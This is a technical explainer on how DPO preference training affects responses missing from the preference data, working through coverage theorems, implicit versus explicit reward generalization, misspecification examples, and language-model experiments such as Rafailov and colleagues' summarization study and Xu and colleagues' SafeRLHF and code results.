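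### A good response that nobody compared

A good response can also be absent from the data, so that it has no label to be unlucky with. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* states in Theorem 4.1 that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of such a response unchanged, however high its true reward. The proof assumes that training changes the log-ratio f of each response by

f_{t+1}(x, y) = f_t(x, y) − α g_t(x, y) + O(α²),

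where α is the learning rate and g_t is the derivative of the loss with respect to that response's log-ratio alone. An absent response doesn't appear in the loss, so its g_t is zero. The proof then drops the O(α²) remainder, because learning rates are usually around 10⁻⁵.

This rule treats the log-ratios as if training could change each one separately. That can't be exactly right, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose one step raises the preferred response's log-ratio by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.1:

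| | Preferred | Rejected | Absent, good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 1 |
| After applying the rule | 0.111 | 0.452 | 0.400 | 0.963 |
| After rescaling | 0.115 | 0.470 | 0.415 | 1 |

The rule leaves almost 4% of the probability unaccounted for. Rescaling gives the update that a tabular softmax policy would make if its two logits moved by 0.1. The absent response keeps its logit but gains probability, whatever its quality, because the rejected response started out more likely than the preferred one. A small learning rate doesn't remove this discrepancy, because the change that the rule omits is proportional to α, like the changes it keeps.

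For a tabular policy, the theorem is correct if we replace "probability" with "logit". But a good response can lose probability even if its logit doesn't change, because other logits can rise. In the table's example, the absent response's probability drops from 40% to 7% when the preferred response's logit rises by 4 and the rejected one's falls by 4.

Kim and colleagues, at least one of whom also co-wrote *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, use a similar rule that multiplies each change by the square of the response's own derivative with respect to the parameters. The rule leaves out the products between different responses' derivatives, through which training on one response changes another.

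In a language model experiment with 64 prompts, one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but barely changed the probability of an unrelated response. A lightly edited copy of the preferred response became noticeably more likely, even though it wasn't in the training pair. So the theorem was roughly right for unrelated text over one step, but wrong for similar text. A good answer may therefore gain probability if it resembles a preferred response, but not if it takes a different approach.

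Kim and colleagues show that training raises a response in the data if it wins more often than the current policy implies and lowers it if it wins less often. At the start of DPO training, the implied win rate is 50% for every response, so training lowers a good response that has lost its only comparison. This result is also exact for a tabular policy when stated in terms of logits.

### When the preferred responses come from elsewhere

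*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also derives a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, that policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β).

The ratio of π_w to π_l is zero for a response that appears only as the rejected one, so the formula removes it. For a response absent from the data, the ratio is 0/0 and the formula is undefined.

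A common way of building preference data can therefore undervalue good responses even without unlucky labels. Suppose a stronger model writes all the preferred responses and the reference policy writes the rejected ones. With β = 1, the reference policy cancels and the formula reduces to π_w, the stronger model's distribution. Any response that the stronger model never writes then gets zero probability, even if the reference policy writes it and it is excellent. More data from the same two sources wouldn't correct this, because the labels record which model wrote each response.

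The paper's experiments support a related practical claim, that the quality of the preferred responses matters most. The researchers used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with a baseline's. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

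| Preferred response | Rejected response | Trained on Open Assistant 2 | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |

Replacing the best response with a low-quality one lowered the score by 5.7 points on one dataset and 10.7 on the other. Replacing the worst rejected response with a much better one lowered it by only 1.3 and 2.9. We would expect this if DPO can't promote good responses that are missing from its data. But the experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the runs without the best response also trained the model toward a worse one. Tracking the probability of the omitted best responses would have been a more direct test.

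One result looks more like damage to an existing ability. The starting model scored 74.3 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Training on the low-quality preferred responses from Open Assistant 2 lowered the score to 66.5, while training on the best ones lowered it only to 72.3.

### The trade-off between the two errors

A rule that lowers the probability of every uncertain response prevents poor ones from becoming more likely by luck, but it also lowers the probability of good ones that already had a high probability. For example, suppose y₁ and y₂ each have a true reward of 0.5, and many comparisons have shown that they are equally good. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.1 each and y₃ a probability of 0.8. Raters have compared y₃ only once, with y₁. We don't know whether y₃ is good, with a reward of 1, or poor, with a reward of 0.

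Here are the average true rewards under three ways of handling y₃:

| Rule | y₃ is good and wins | y₃ is good but loses | y₃ is poor but wins | y₃ is poor and loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the label, as DPO does in the limit | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lower every uncertain response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep y₃ at its reference probability | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Following the label gives both the best and the worst result. Lowering y₃ avoids the reward of 0 after a lucky win, but loses almost half the reference policy's reward if y₃ is good. Keeping y₃ at 0.8 preserves it whether it is good or poor.

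The rule with the highest expected reward depends on how likely y₃ is to be good before we see the label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a good y₃ beats y₁ about 62% of the time and a poor one about 38%. Lowering y₃'s probability is best if the chance that y₃ is good is below 38%, following the label is best between 38% and 70%, and keeping the reference probability is best above 70%.

The preference data contain only one comparison with y₃, so they can't supply that starting estimate. It has to come from other evidence about how reliable the reference policy is on this kind of prompt. The final method in Rashidinejad and Tian, which adjusts labels during training to keep poorly covered pairs near their starting point, leaves this judgment to the developer. One setting controls how strongly training favours well-covered responses, and another controls how strongly it preserves the initial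 model's preferences where data are scarce.

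## How well does the implicit reward rank responses it never saw?

A DPO-style loss does not constrain the implicit reward of a response absent from the preference data, but the neural network's shared weights still produce one. The loss does not ensure that this reward agrees with how raters would have judged the response.

Researchers usually test the implicit reward by its accuracy on pairs the model didn't train on, which is how often the preferred response gets the higher reward. A tie counts as half. Random guessing scores 50%.

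### When the shared features are right

*The Importance of Online Data*, which proved that DPO needs global coverage, also describes a case where DPO finds the best response without seeing it. This is the earlier example with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where comparing only y₁ with y₂ determines how y₃ compares with them. The policy starts uniform, and its logits are weighted sums of the same features. Swapping the reward weights to fit the paper's conclusion makes the true rewards 1, 5.5 and 10.

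With enough labels, DPO learns that y₂'s implicit reward is 4.5 higher than y₁'s, so the policy must also give y₃ an implicit reward 4.5 higher than y₂'s. At β = 1, the probabilities go from a third each to 0.01% for y₁ and 1.1% for y₂, the two compared responses, and 98.9% for y₃, the best response.

The drop in the preferred response's probability doesn't depend on these numbers. Evenly spaced logits give probabilities in the ratio 1 : k : k² for some positive k, so y₂ has probability k/(1 + k + k²). This is at most ⅓, and equals ⅓ only at the starting point, k = 1. Any training that separates y₁ from y₂ therefore makes y₂ less likely, so likelihood displacement is a side effect of improvement here. The paper argues for this explanation over the one in *From r to Q*, which assumes that the reference policy imitates the preferred responses. The paper argues that it is more realistic for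 both responses in a pair to come from the reference policy.

The result needs two assumptions. One is that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features that the policy uses. The other is that the data cover the features, even if they don't cover the responses. If φ(y) is the feature vector of y and Σ is the average of φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ over the responses in the data, the paper requires that

E[φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y)] ≤ C_π, with y drawn from π,

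for every policy π and some finite C_π. In the example, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is 2 for y₁ and y₂ and 10 for y₃, so the average is finite for any policy. In a tabular policy each response has a feature of its own, Σ has no inverse, and an absent response has no finite value.

This second condition is slightly too weak for preference data, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If the features of y₁, y₂ and y₃ were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the condition would still hold, but comparing y₁ with y₂ would determine only the difference between the two weights, leaving the reward of y₃ relative to the other two undetermined. The feature differences between compared responses must span the feature differences between all the responses to be ranked.

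The first condition is harder to check. Suppose answer y₁ is short, y₂ is medium-length and y₃ is very long, and raters like medium-length answers best, with true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 0. The comparisons between y₁ and y₂ and the trained policy are the same as before, but training now lowers the average true reward from 2.17 to 0.06.

*The Importance of Online Data* also reports a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses. The best response was not among those 50. DPO raised its probability while the preferred responses became less likely on average, and training an explicit reward model followed by reinforcement learning did the same. The design favoured this outcome because going further in the direction suggested by the data was bound to be right. The absolute values of each response's features add up to 1, and the true reward puts a weight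 of 5 on the first feature and weights between −2 and 2 on the others. The highest possible reward is therefore 5, which the best response reaches because its first feature is 1 and the rest are 0.

A second simulation removed the shared features. It had 500 responses with random rewards and comparisons among only half of them. The average probability of the other half rose during DPO training. This is puzzling because tabular training keeps the average logit of the compared responses fixed, so from a uniform start their total probability should grow as their logits spread out. Some other detail of the run, such as the optimizer or the starting policy, must explain the rise. The policy still has no basis for picking out the good responses in the unseen half, because the data contain no information about their rewards.

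### What a new response has in common with the old ones

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reach a much less favourable result. They start from one language model and train it in two ways on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit reward model computes

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the hidden embedding after the network has read the prompt and the whole response, and u is a learned vector. The implicit reward model uses β times the log-ratio, as DPO does. The only difference is how each turns the network's output into a reward.

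To analyze training, they hold the hidden embeddings fixed. One gradient step on a pair then changes the explicit reward of a new response in proportion to

h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)].

A response absent from the preference data gains implicit reward if the network represents it as more similar to the preferred response than to the rejected one, even if it shares no words with either. The implicit reward also depends on which tokens the responses contain.

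Their Theorem 2 covers one-token training responses and assumes that both models can rank every training pair correctly and that the learning rate is small. Both models then fit the training data perfectly, but on pairs of tokens that never appear in training, the implicit reward model's accuracy is exactly 50% at every training step. Training changes only the unembeddings of the compared tokens, so the logits of unseen tokens don't change. Their log-probabilities change only through the sum that normalizes the softmax, which is the same for all of them, so the implicit rewards of any two unseen tokens stay tied.

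The theorem shows that the explicit model's vector u approaches the direction that separates preferred from rejected embeddings with the widest margin, and that the model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. Depending on the embeddings, that could be all new pairs or none, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model generalizes.

Theorem 2 and the three-response example disagree because they hold different parts of the final layer fixed. In the example, the features act as fixed unembeddings and training changes the vector they multiply, so the logit of an unseen response changes by φ(y) · [φ(y_w) − φ(y_l)]. Theorem 2 instead fixes that vector and trains the unembeddings. Ordinary training changes both, so we shouldn't expect exact ties in a real model. *Unintentional Unalignment* found that tokens outside the pair gain probability, though they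 aren't always the right tokens.

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, prove a positive result in nearly the same setting as Theorem 2. Their prompts ask whether the model would say a given statement, such as one that expresses caution about money. The responses are always "Yes" and "No". For a new prompt x̃, the gap in implicit reward between the right answer and the wrong one grows at a rate proportional to

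Σᵢ σ(−rᵢ) · [(ẽ_w − ẽ_l) · (e_w,i − e_l,i)] · [g(x̃) · g(xᵢ)].

Here rᵢ is the current gap on training pair i, g(x) is the hidden embedding at the end of the prompt, and each e is a vector with a 1 for one token and 0 for all others. The first bracket is 2 if the new prompt and the training prompt have the same right answer and −2 if they have opposite ones. Suppose the right answer to the new prompt is "Yes", and its embedding has a dot product of 0.8 with that of a training prompt where "Yes" is right and 0.3 with that of one where "No" is right. At the start of training, when σ(−rᵢ) is ½, the two training prompts contribute 0.8 and −0.3. The total is positive, so training moves the model toward "Yes" on the new prompt.

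If the new pair is "Sure" against "Never", the first bracket is zero for every training pair and the gap doesn't change. The same equation produces both results. If absence is defined by prompt, "Yes" counts as absent for any new prompt, even though the network has already learned how to treat that token from other prompts. Razin and colleagues also make this contrast, and consider new responses the more realistic case.

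Im and Li bound the error on new prompts after a finite number of training steps. The conditions for the bound depend on how many kinds of preference the data contain and how similar the responses are in structure, and more examples of each kind shorten the training needed. They count a prompt as correct if the implicit reward gap is above zero, meaning the policy favors the right answer over the wrong one more than the reference policy does. The policy may still give the wrong answer more often than the right one.

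### Accuracy on reworded responses

Razin and colleagues tested their prediction on similar prompts, without fixing the hidden embeddings. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. On these responses, both the explicit and implicit reward models reached 100% accuracy, for new prompts as well as training prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit models fell to about 2%.

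An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement whenever the wording was new. The analysis of gradient steps suggests why. For two tokens in different positions, the effect of raising one on the other has a coefficient of

1[same token] − p − q + s,

where p is the probability of the new token in the old token's position, q is the probability of the old token in the new token's position, and s is the sum over all tokens of the product of their two probabilities. Suppose the model has learned to say "agree" in a preferred response, and in both positions it gives "agree" a probability of 0.5 and a synonym 0.4, with the rest spread thinly. If the new response also says "agree", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41. If it uses the synonym, it is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49. The synonym is the trained word's main competitor, so it loses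 most when that word gains. Rewordings of a rejected response can gain in the same way.

Longer and more varied data produced a smaller gap. The next experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters each. The table gives accuracies averaged over models, test sets and three runs. UltraFeedback consists mostly of general chat, and RewardMATH of solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
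|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New examples from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the clearest evidence that the implicit reward depended on wording. Both models had learned to judge solutions in RewardMATH almost perfectly, but on another collection of math solutions the implicit model did little better than chance. In the third row, however, the implicit model leads by ten points on subjects it hadn't trained on. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for that lead and leave it to future work. So the implicit reward isn't always worse on unseen responses, and dependence on wording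 can't be the only difference between the two models.

They did rule out another explanation, that an implicit reward model's task is harder because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They prove that it can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If that probability starts at one in a billion, with δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it need not rise above about 150 in a billion.

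An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, confirmed that a model can rank responses well without being able to generate correct ones. A one-billion-parameter model trained to distinguish these routes from false ones was 99.3% accurate on new graphs as an implicit reward model, against 98.0% for the explicit version, but it generated no correct routes. Accuracy, like the loss, depends only on how the responses in each pair compare, so high accuracy doesn't show which responses the policy makes likely.

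### Comparing finished models

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares released models, testing 24 setups for scoring responses on 1,097 sets of four responses. The responses in a set differ in style, such as formality or length, and each has its own prompts that it fits better than the other three do. In the safety category, for example, one prompt asks for a definition of armed robbery for a legal document, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers.

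Chance level in this design is exactly 50% for ranking pairs and 25% for picking the best of four responses. A reward model would get these scores if it ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt.

| Model | Type | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
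| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

Zhou and Li conclude from the two Tulu models, which share a backbone, that explicit reward models judge better than DPO policies. The seven-point gap fits that claim, but a shared backbone doesn't guarantee the same preference data or training recipe. The other models in the table differ in both backbone and data, and the explicit RM-Mistral-7B did worse than both DPO models. Razin and colleagues trained their models in matched pairs, so their results are better evidence about the effect of the reward's form, while Zhou and Li's figures show how implicit and explicit rewards perform in models that people use.

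The scoring may also have put the DPO models at a disadvantage. Their score is a sum of log-ratios over all tokens, with no adjustment for length, and the most verbose responses were about twice as long as the most concise. If training has made typical text slightly less likely per token, the sum lowers the scores of longer responses more, whatever the prompt asks for. Language models wrote the benchmark's prompts and responses, so the ranking of models might differ on human-written text.

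### When the policy can't express the true reward

In the example with the three answer lengths, the policy went wrong because its features couldn't represent raters' preference for a medium answer. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study the general case in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. A statistical model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. For DPO, this happens when no policy in the class has an implicit reward that matches the true one.

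With unlimited labels, they show, DPO picks the implicit reward r that minimizes

Σ n(y, y′) · KL(p\*(y ≻ y′) ‖ p_r(y ≻ y′)).

The sum runs over all pairs, n(y, y′) is the number of times raters compared y with y′, p\* is the true preference probability, and p_r is the preference probability that r implies. If some policy matches p\* on every pair, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the trade-off depends on the counts.

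The example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so y₂ is best. The policy has one parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ raises the logit of y₁ and lowers that of y₂, while the logit of y₃ stays at zero, so the policy cannot rank both y₁ and y₂ above y₃. Comparisons between y₁ and y₃ therefore push θ up, while the other two kinds of comparison push it down.

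We can solve this example exactly for different counts. The table uses β = 1 and starts from a uniform policy.

| Comparisons | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Only y₁ with y₃ | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| 80% y₁ with y₃, 10% each of the others | 0.442 | 0.236 | 0.323 | 1.91 |
| A third of each | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
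| RLHF with the true reward | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

When raters compare only y₁ with y₃, the probability of the best response, y₂, falls from 33% to 9%. In the favourable case, shared parameters instead raised the absent best response's probability to 99%. DPO fits the comparisons it has perfectly in both cases. Adding a few comparisons with y₂ isn't enough to correct the ranking. If comparisons of y₂ with y₁ and of y₂ with y₃ are equally common, DPO ranks y₁ above y₂ whenever comparisons of y₁ with y₃ make up more than about 65% of the data, even with unlimited labels and correct label probabilities.

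RLHF does better within the same one-parameter class because it maximizes the average reward of the policy's responses, which doesn't depend on the pair counts. But RLHF in the last row uses the true reward. An explicit reward model with the same restriction as the policy would make the same trade-offs as DPO, so RLHF's advantage depends on having a reward model that can represent more than the policy can.

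Gopalan and colleagues use the example to argue that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO to find the best policy. The reference policy gives every response a probability of a third, so no response can become more than three times as likely. The example doesn't contradict the guarantee in *The Importance of Online Data*, which also assumes that the implicit reward is close to the true reward on typical responses. The policy in the example has only one parameter, so it can't satisfy that assumption.

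How much this matters for a language model depends on whether it can fit all its comparisons at once. The model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it can't express every reward function, and Gopalan and colleagues take misspecification to be the normal case. But it usually has far more parameters than its dataset has comparisons, so it may be able to fit every training pair. If it can, the counts no longer force a trade-off at the minimum of the loss. They can still influence a short training run, because a more frequent type of comparison contributes more gradient steps before training stops.

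## What has been measured in language models?

Any particular long response has a very low probability under a language model, which toy examples with three or four responses don't show. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.6. The probability of the whole response is then 0.6²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Even at 0.9 per token, it is less than one in a billion. Before training begins, nearly all the probability is therefore on responses absent from the data, with almost none on the two responses in a preference pair.

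Even successful training leaves almost all of the probability on absent responses. If DPO raises the preferred response's probability per token from 0.6 to 0.7, the response becomes about 20 trillion times as likely, but its probability is still only about 10⁻³¹. If the probabilities of both responses fell to zero, all the others would gain only about 10⁻⁴⁴ in total. Good models also put most of their probability on absent responses, so this is not a useful sign of bad training. It is more useful to know which absent responses gain probability and whether raters would like them.

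The log-probabilities of the training pairs still give indirect evidence about responses outside the data. All responses depend on the same network weights, so when a preferred response becomes much less likely, many similar texts probably do too, and their combined probability can be large.

### The probability of the training pairs

*Rethinking DPO* tracked log(π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)), the log of the pair's total probability, while training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training made 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, roughly 640 pairs, at β = 0.1. The total fell gradually under DPO and stayed stable under the paper's own variant, which bounds the influence of the rejected response. The paper shows these totals only as curves, from one run per method.

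This total nearly equals the probability of the likelier response. If the preferred response has a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −120, the log of their summed probabilities differs from −100 by about two billionths. Since DPO lowered the probability of rejected responses more sharply, the fall in the total mostly repeats the finding that preferred responses became less likely. *Rethinking DPO* infers from this fall that texts unlike the training data became more likely, but it didn't measure the probability of any such text.

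The paper gives an example of each model's output after the 100 passes, when prompted to solve X² + 3 = 12 for X.

| Method | Preferred responses in training | KL divergence from the reference policy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Less likely | 372 | Repeats the equation over and over |
| DPO with a supervised term | Close to certain | 347 | A long string of meaningless fractions |
| DPOP, which penalizes a fall in the preferred response | Slightly more likely | 240 | 0.8 |
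| Bounded variant | Slightly more likely | 177 | 3 or −3, after a slip in the working |

The model in the second row had practically memorized the preferred responses, so they held most of the probability on their own prompts, which is unusual. Its answer to this prompt was still as bad as DPO's. One prompt can't rank the methods, but it shows that a high probability on the training responses doesn't guarantee sensible output.

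These conditions were also much harsher than usual. The paper's main experiments used a learning rate at least 50 times lower and at most three passes over the full dataset. In those experiments, DPO raised the same model's average score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 23.0 to 25.3.

### Which absent responses gain?

Researchers can't list every possible long response, so they track a few. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* tests the squeezing effect with a constructed sequence. Each token in it is the one the model assigns the highest probability, given the preceding tokens of an existing response. The probability of this sequence rose steadily during DPO, even as the ordinary responses became less likely.

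This result supports the claim that probability concentrates on tokens that were already likely. It is weaker evidence of what the model would write, because each token is the most likely continuation of someone else's text, not of the tokens chosen before it. The thesis notes that the resulting sequence may not be fluent or even grammatical.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracks a response that the model could produce. The researchers sampled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and used the five most likely correct ones as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected. If the model's single most likely output wasn't a preferred response, they deliberately left it out of both groups and tracked its log-probability alongside theirs. The test illustrates a theorem that DPO can move probability to outputs that were likely from the start. But it tracks only the absent response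 the theorem implies is most likely to gain probability, so it doesn't measure how much moved to others.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) replicated the earlier findings on Pythia-410M, a model from a family released in 2023, trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Preferred and rejected responses could both become less likely even as the gap between them grew. Probability concentrated on outputs in which the model was already confident, and the probability of initially unlikely responses fell disproportionately. The three recent tests that name their models, two on Qwen and this one, all used ones with about half a billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about much larger models.

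*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trains a model with DPO plus a supervised term that keeps up the likelihood of preferred responses. The average reward of preferred responses stayed between −0.072 and 0.052, while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. The model still lost ability on tasks it wasn't being trained for, so likelihood displacement, the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses that is often blamed for such losses, can't be their only cause. This result is consistent with the algebra, since fixing the likelihood of preferred responses doesn't determine how the remaining probability is divided among absent ones. It is also consistent with ordinary forgetting, in which training on one task overwrites what a network learned for another.

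### Bringing the data closer to the model

If DPO goes wrong on responses that the data don't cover, it should improve when the data resemble what the model writes. Xu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Llama-2-7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for both helpfulness and safety. They marked the more helpful response in a pair as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Separate models released with the dataset scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to the Beaver model, which scores zero.

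| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
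| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The extra fine-tuning raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a smaller distance between the model and the preference data. But the fine-tuning also taught the model to imitate safe answers, which alone would raise the safety rate. Helpfulness improved by 2.78 for PPO and 2.57 for DPO after the same step, so at least part of the benefit isn't specific to DPO.

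When both responses in a pair are unsafe, DPO trains the model to favour one unsafe response over the other. Removing these pairs improved both safety and helpfulness, even though it left fewer responses in the training data. Bad examples among the preferred responses must therefore explain part of DPO's poor results. Then removing the pairs in which both responses were safe lowered the helpfulness score by more than five points, because those comparisons had taught the model to be helpful.

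Iterative DPO addresses coverage most directly. The model writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and the trained policy becomes the reference policy for the next round. The method matched PPO's safety rate by the second round. But it changed the sources of the responses and labels, the reference policy and the amount of training at once, so we can't attribute the improvement to coverage alone. Helpfulness stayed well below PPO's, even though the pairs came from the model itself.

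### Win rates that rise and then fall

Rafailov and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, also in 2024. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 new posts with human-written ones, at four points during a single pass over the data and again at the end.

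For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the reverse KL divergence from the reference policy and then fell. Where β allowed a large divergence, most models reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the data and got worse with further training. A win rate based on 256 posts has a standard error of about three points, so small differences between models could be due to chance, but the pattern recurs across the losses and model sizes. The same trend appears in an appendix for DPO and SLiC with Gemma2-2B on Anthropic's dialogue data.

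They fitted the win rates with

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref),

and a and b are constants. The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) had introduced this formula for policies trained against an explicit reward model. A quadratic in d fits DPO-style training about as well, so the good fit doesn't point to a particular mechanism.

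The horizontal axis of these plots shows the reverse KL divergence, which, multiplied by β, equals the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. For responses written by the reference policy, the average is −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is never above zero. At β = 0.1 and a divergence of 40 nats, the policy's own responses therefore have an average implicit reward at least 4 higher than the reference policy's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 4 corresponds to a 98% chance of being preferred.

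In the runs that got worse, the KL divergence kept rising while the win rate fell. The implicit reward of the policy's own summaries therefore rose as GPT-4 chose them less often over the human-written ones. Nearly all of those summaries must have been absent from the preference data, so this is good evidence that the implicit reward becomes wrong on absent responses. It doesn't explain why, because the relation between KL divergence and implicit reward holds for any policy, whatever moved it away from the reference.

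Rafailov and colleagues also compared win rates with the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward, both measured on pairs. Neither was strongly related to summary quality. For IPO, models with higher accuracy had somewhat higher win rates, but only because larger models did better on both. Among models of the same size, the relationship disappeared.

We would expect this if the comparisons leave the policy's own responses unconstrained. Memorizing wrong labels is a weaker explanation, because it should lower accuracy on new pairs as the win rate falls.

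### Is a fall in likelihood harmful?

The same study plotted win rates against the average fall in implicit reward of preferred responses on held-out posts. Win rates again rose and then declined as the fall grew, so the best models had made the preferred responses less likely than the reference policy did. *From r to Q* predicts such a fall when the reference policy already imitates those responses well. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are "even necessary for improvement".

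The plots support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. If the reference policy imitates the preferred responses imperfectly, a better policy could raise their likelihood. The fall is a poor warning sign by itself, because it occurs both when the summaries are improving and when they are getting worse.

### Could something else cause the decline?

**Label noise.** Wrong or inconsistent labels clearly matter in SafeRLHF, and Xu and colleagues name this noise as a cause, alongside the mismatch between model and data. Their programming experiments largely remove the noise, because tests can check whether a program is correct. They trained Code Llama 34B on correct and incorrect solutions to problems from CodeContests, a collection of competition tasks. They had the model write 1,000 programs for each problem, then ran ten that did well on the public tests against hidden tests.

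| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

After one pass of DPO, the model wrote many meaningless snippets of code. This is the clearest case here of bad responses becoming likely despite being absent from the preference data, and noise in the preferences doesn't explain it well. But overly aggressive training can also ruin a model, so the result doesn't show that the DPO loss was the cause. Iterative DPO's low score also counts against a simple explanation based on data coverage, since sampling programs from the model recovered only a small part of the lost ability.

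Raters often prefer longer answers, and DPO can exaggerate this preference. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in log-ratio across a model's own summaries length alone could predict. Length predicted much more of it for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when β kept the policy close to its reference. They suggest that models with limited capacity extrapolate from simple features.

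With a length penalty added to training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate still rose and then fell. The penalty may even have made the decline worse, so length can't be the whole explanation. Length isn't really a competing explanation either, because a preference for longer text can cause harm at lengths that the comparisons never covered, as in the earlier example with short, medium and very long answers.

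At the same β, IPO reached lower divergences than DPO and SLiC and declined less. With the largest model, it hardly declined. IPO's loss constrains absent responses no more than DPO's does, so the lack of constraint isn't enough by itself to produce a decline. The decline also depends on how far training pushes the compared responses apart. It depends on the network too, since larger models did better with the same data and the same absent responses.

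**Too little data for the amount of optimization.** Explicit reward models show a similar limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. They prove that M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can raise the average reward by no more than

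σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The bound applies to any policy learned from the comparisons, with or without an explicit reward model. In this setting, a learner knows nothing about responses outside the comparisons, so only responses inside them can produce a gain.

For 92,000 comparisons, as in the summarization study, the second term is at most about 12, even if every response suits every prompt, so divergence beyond 12 nats would bring no further gain. DPO models trained on Reddit summaries in *The Importance of Online Data* reached 45 and 69 nats. Real networks learn something about absent responses from similar responses in the data, so 12 isn't a firm limit, but the comparison suggests that DPO can go far past the useful range.

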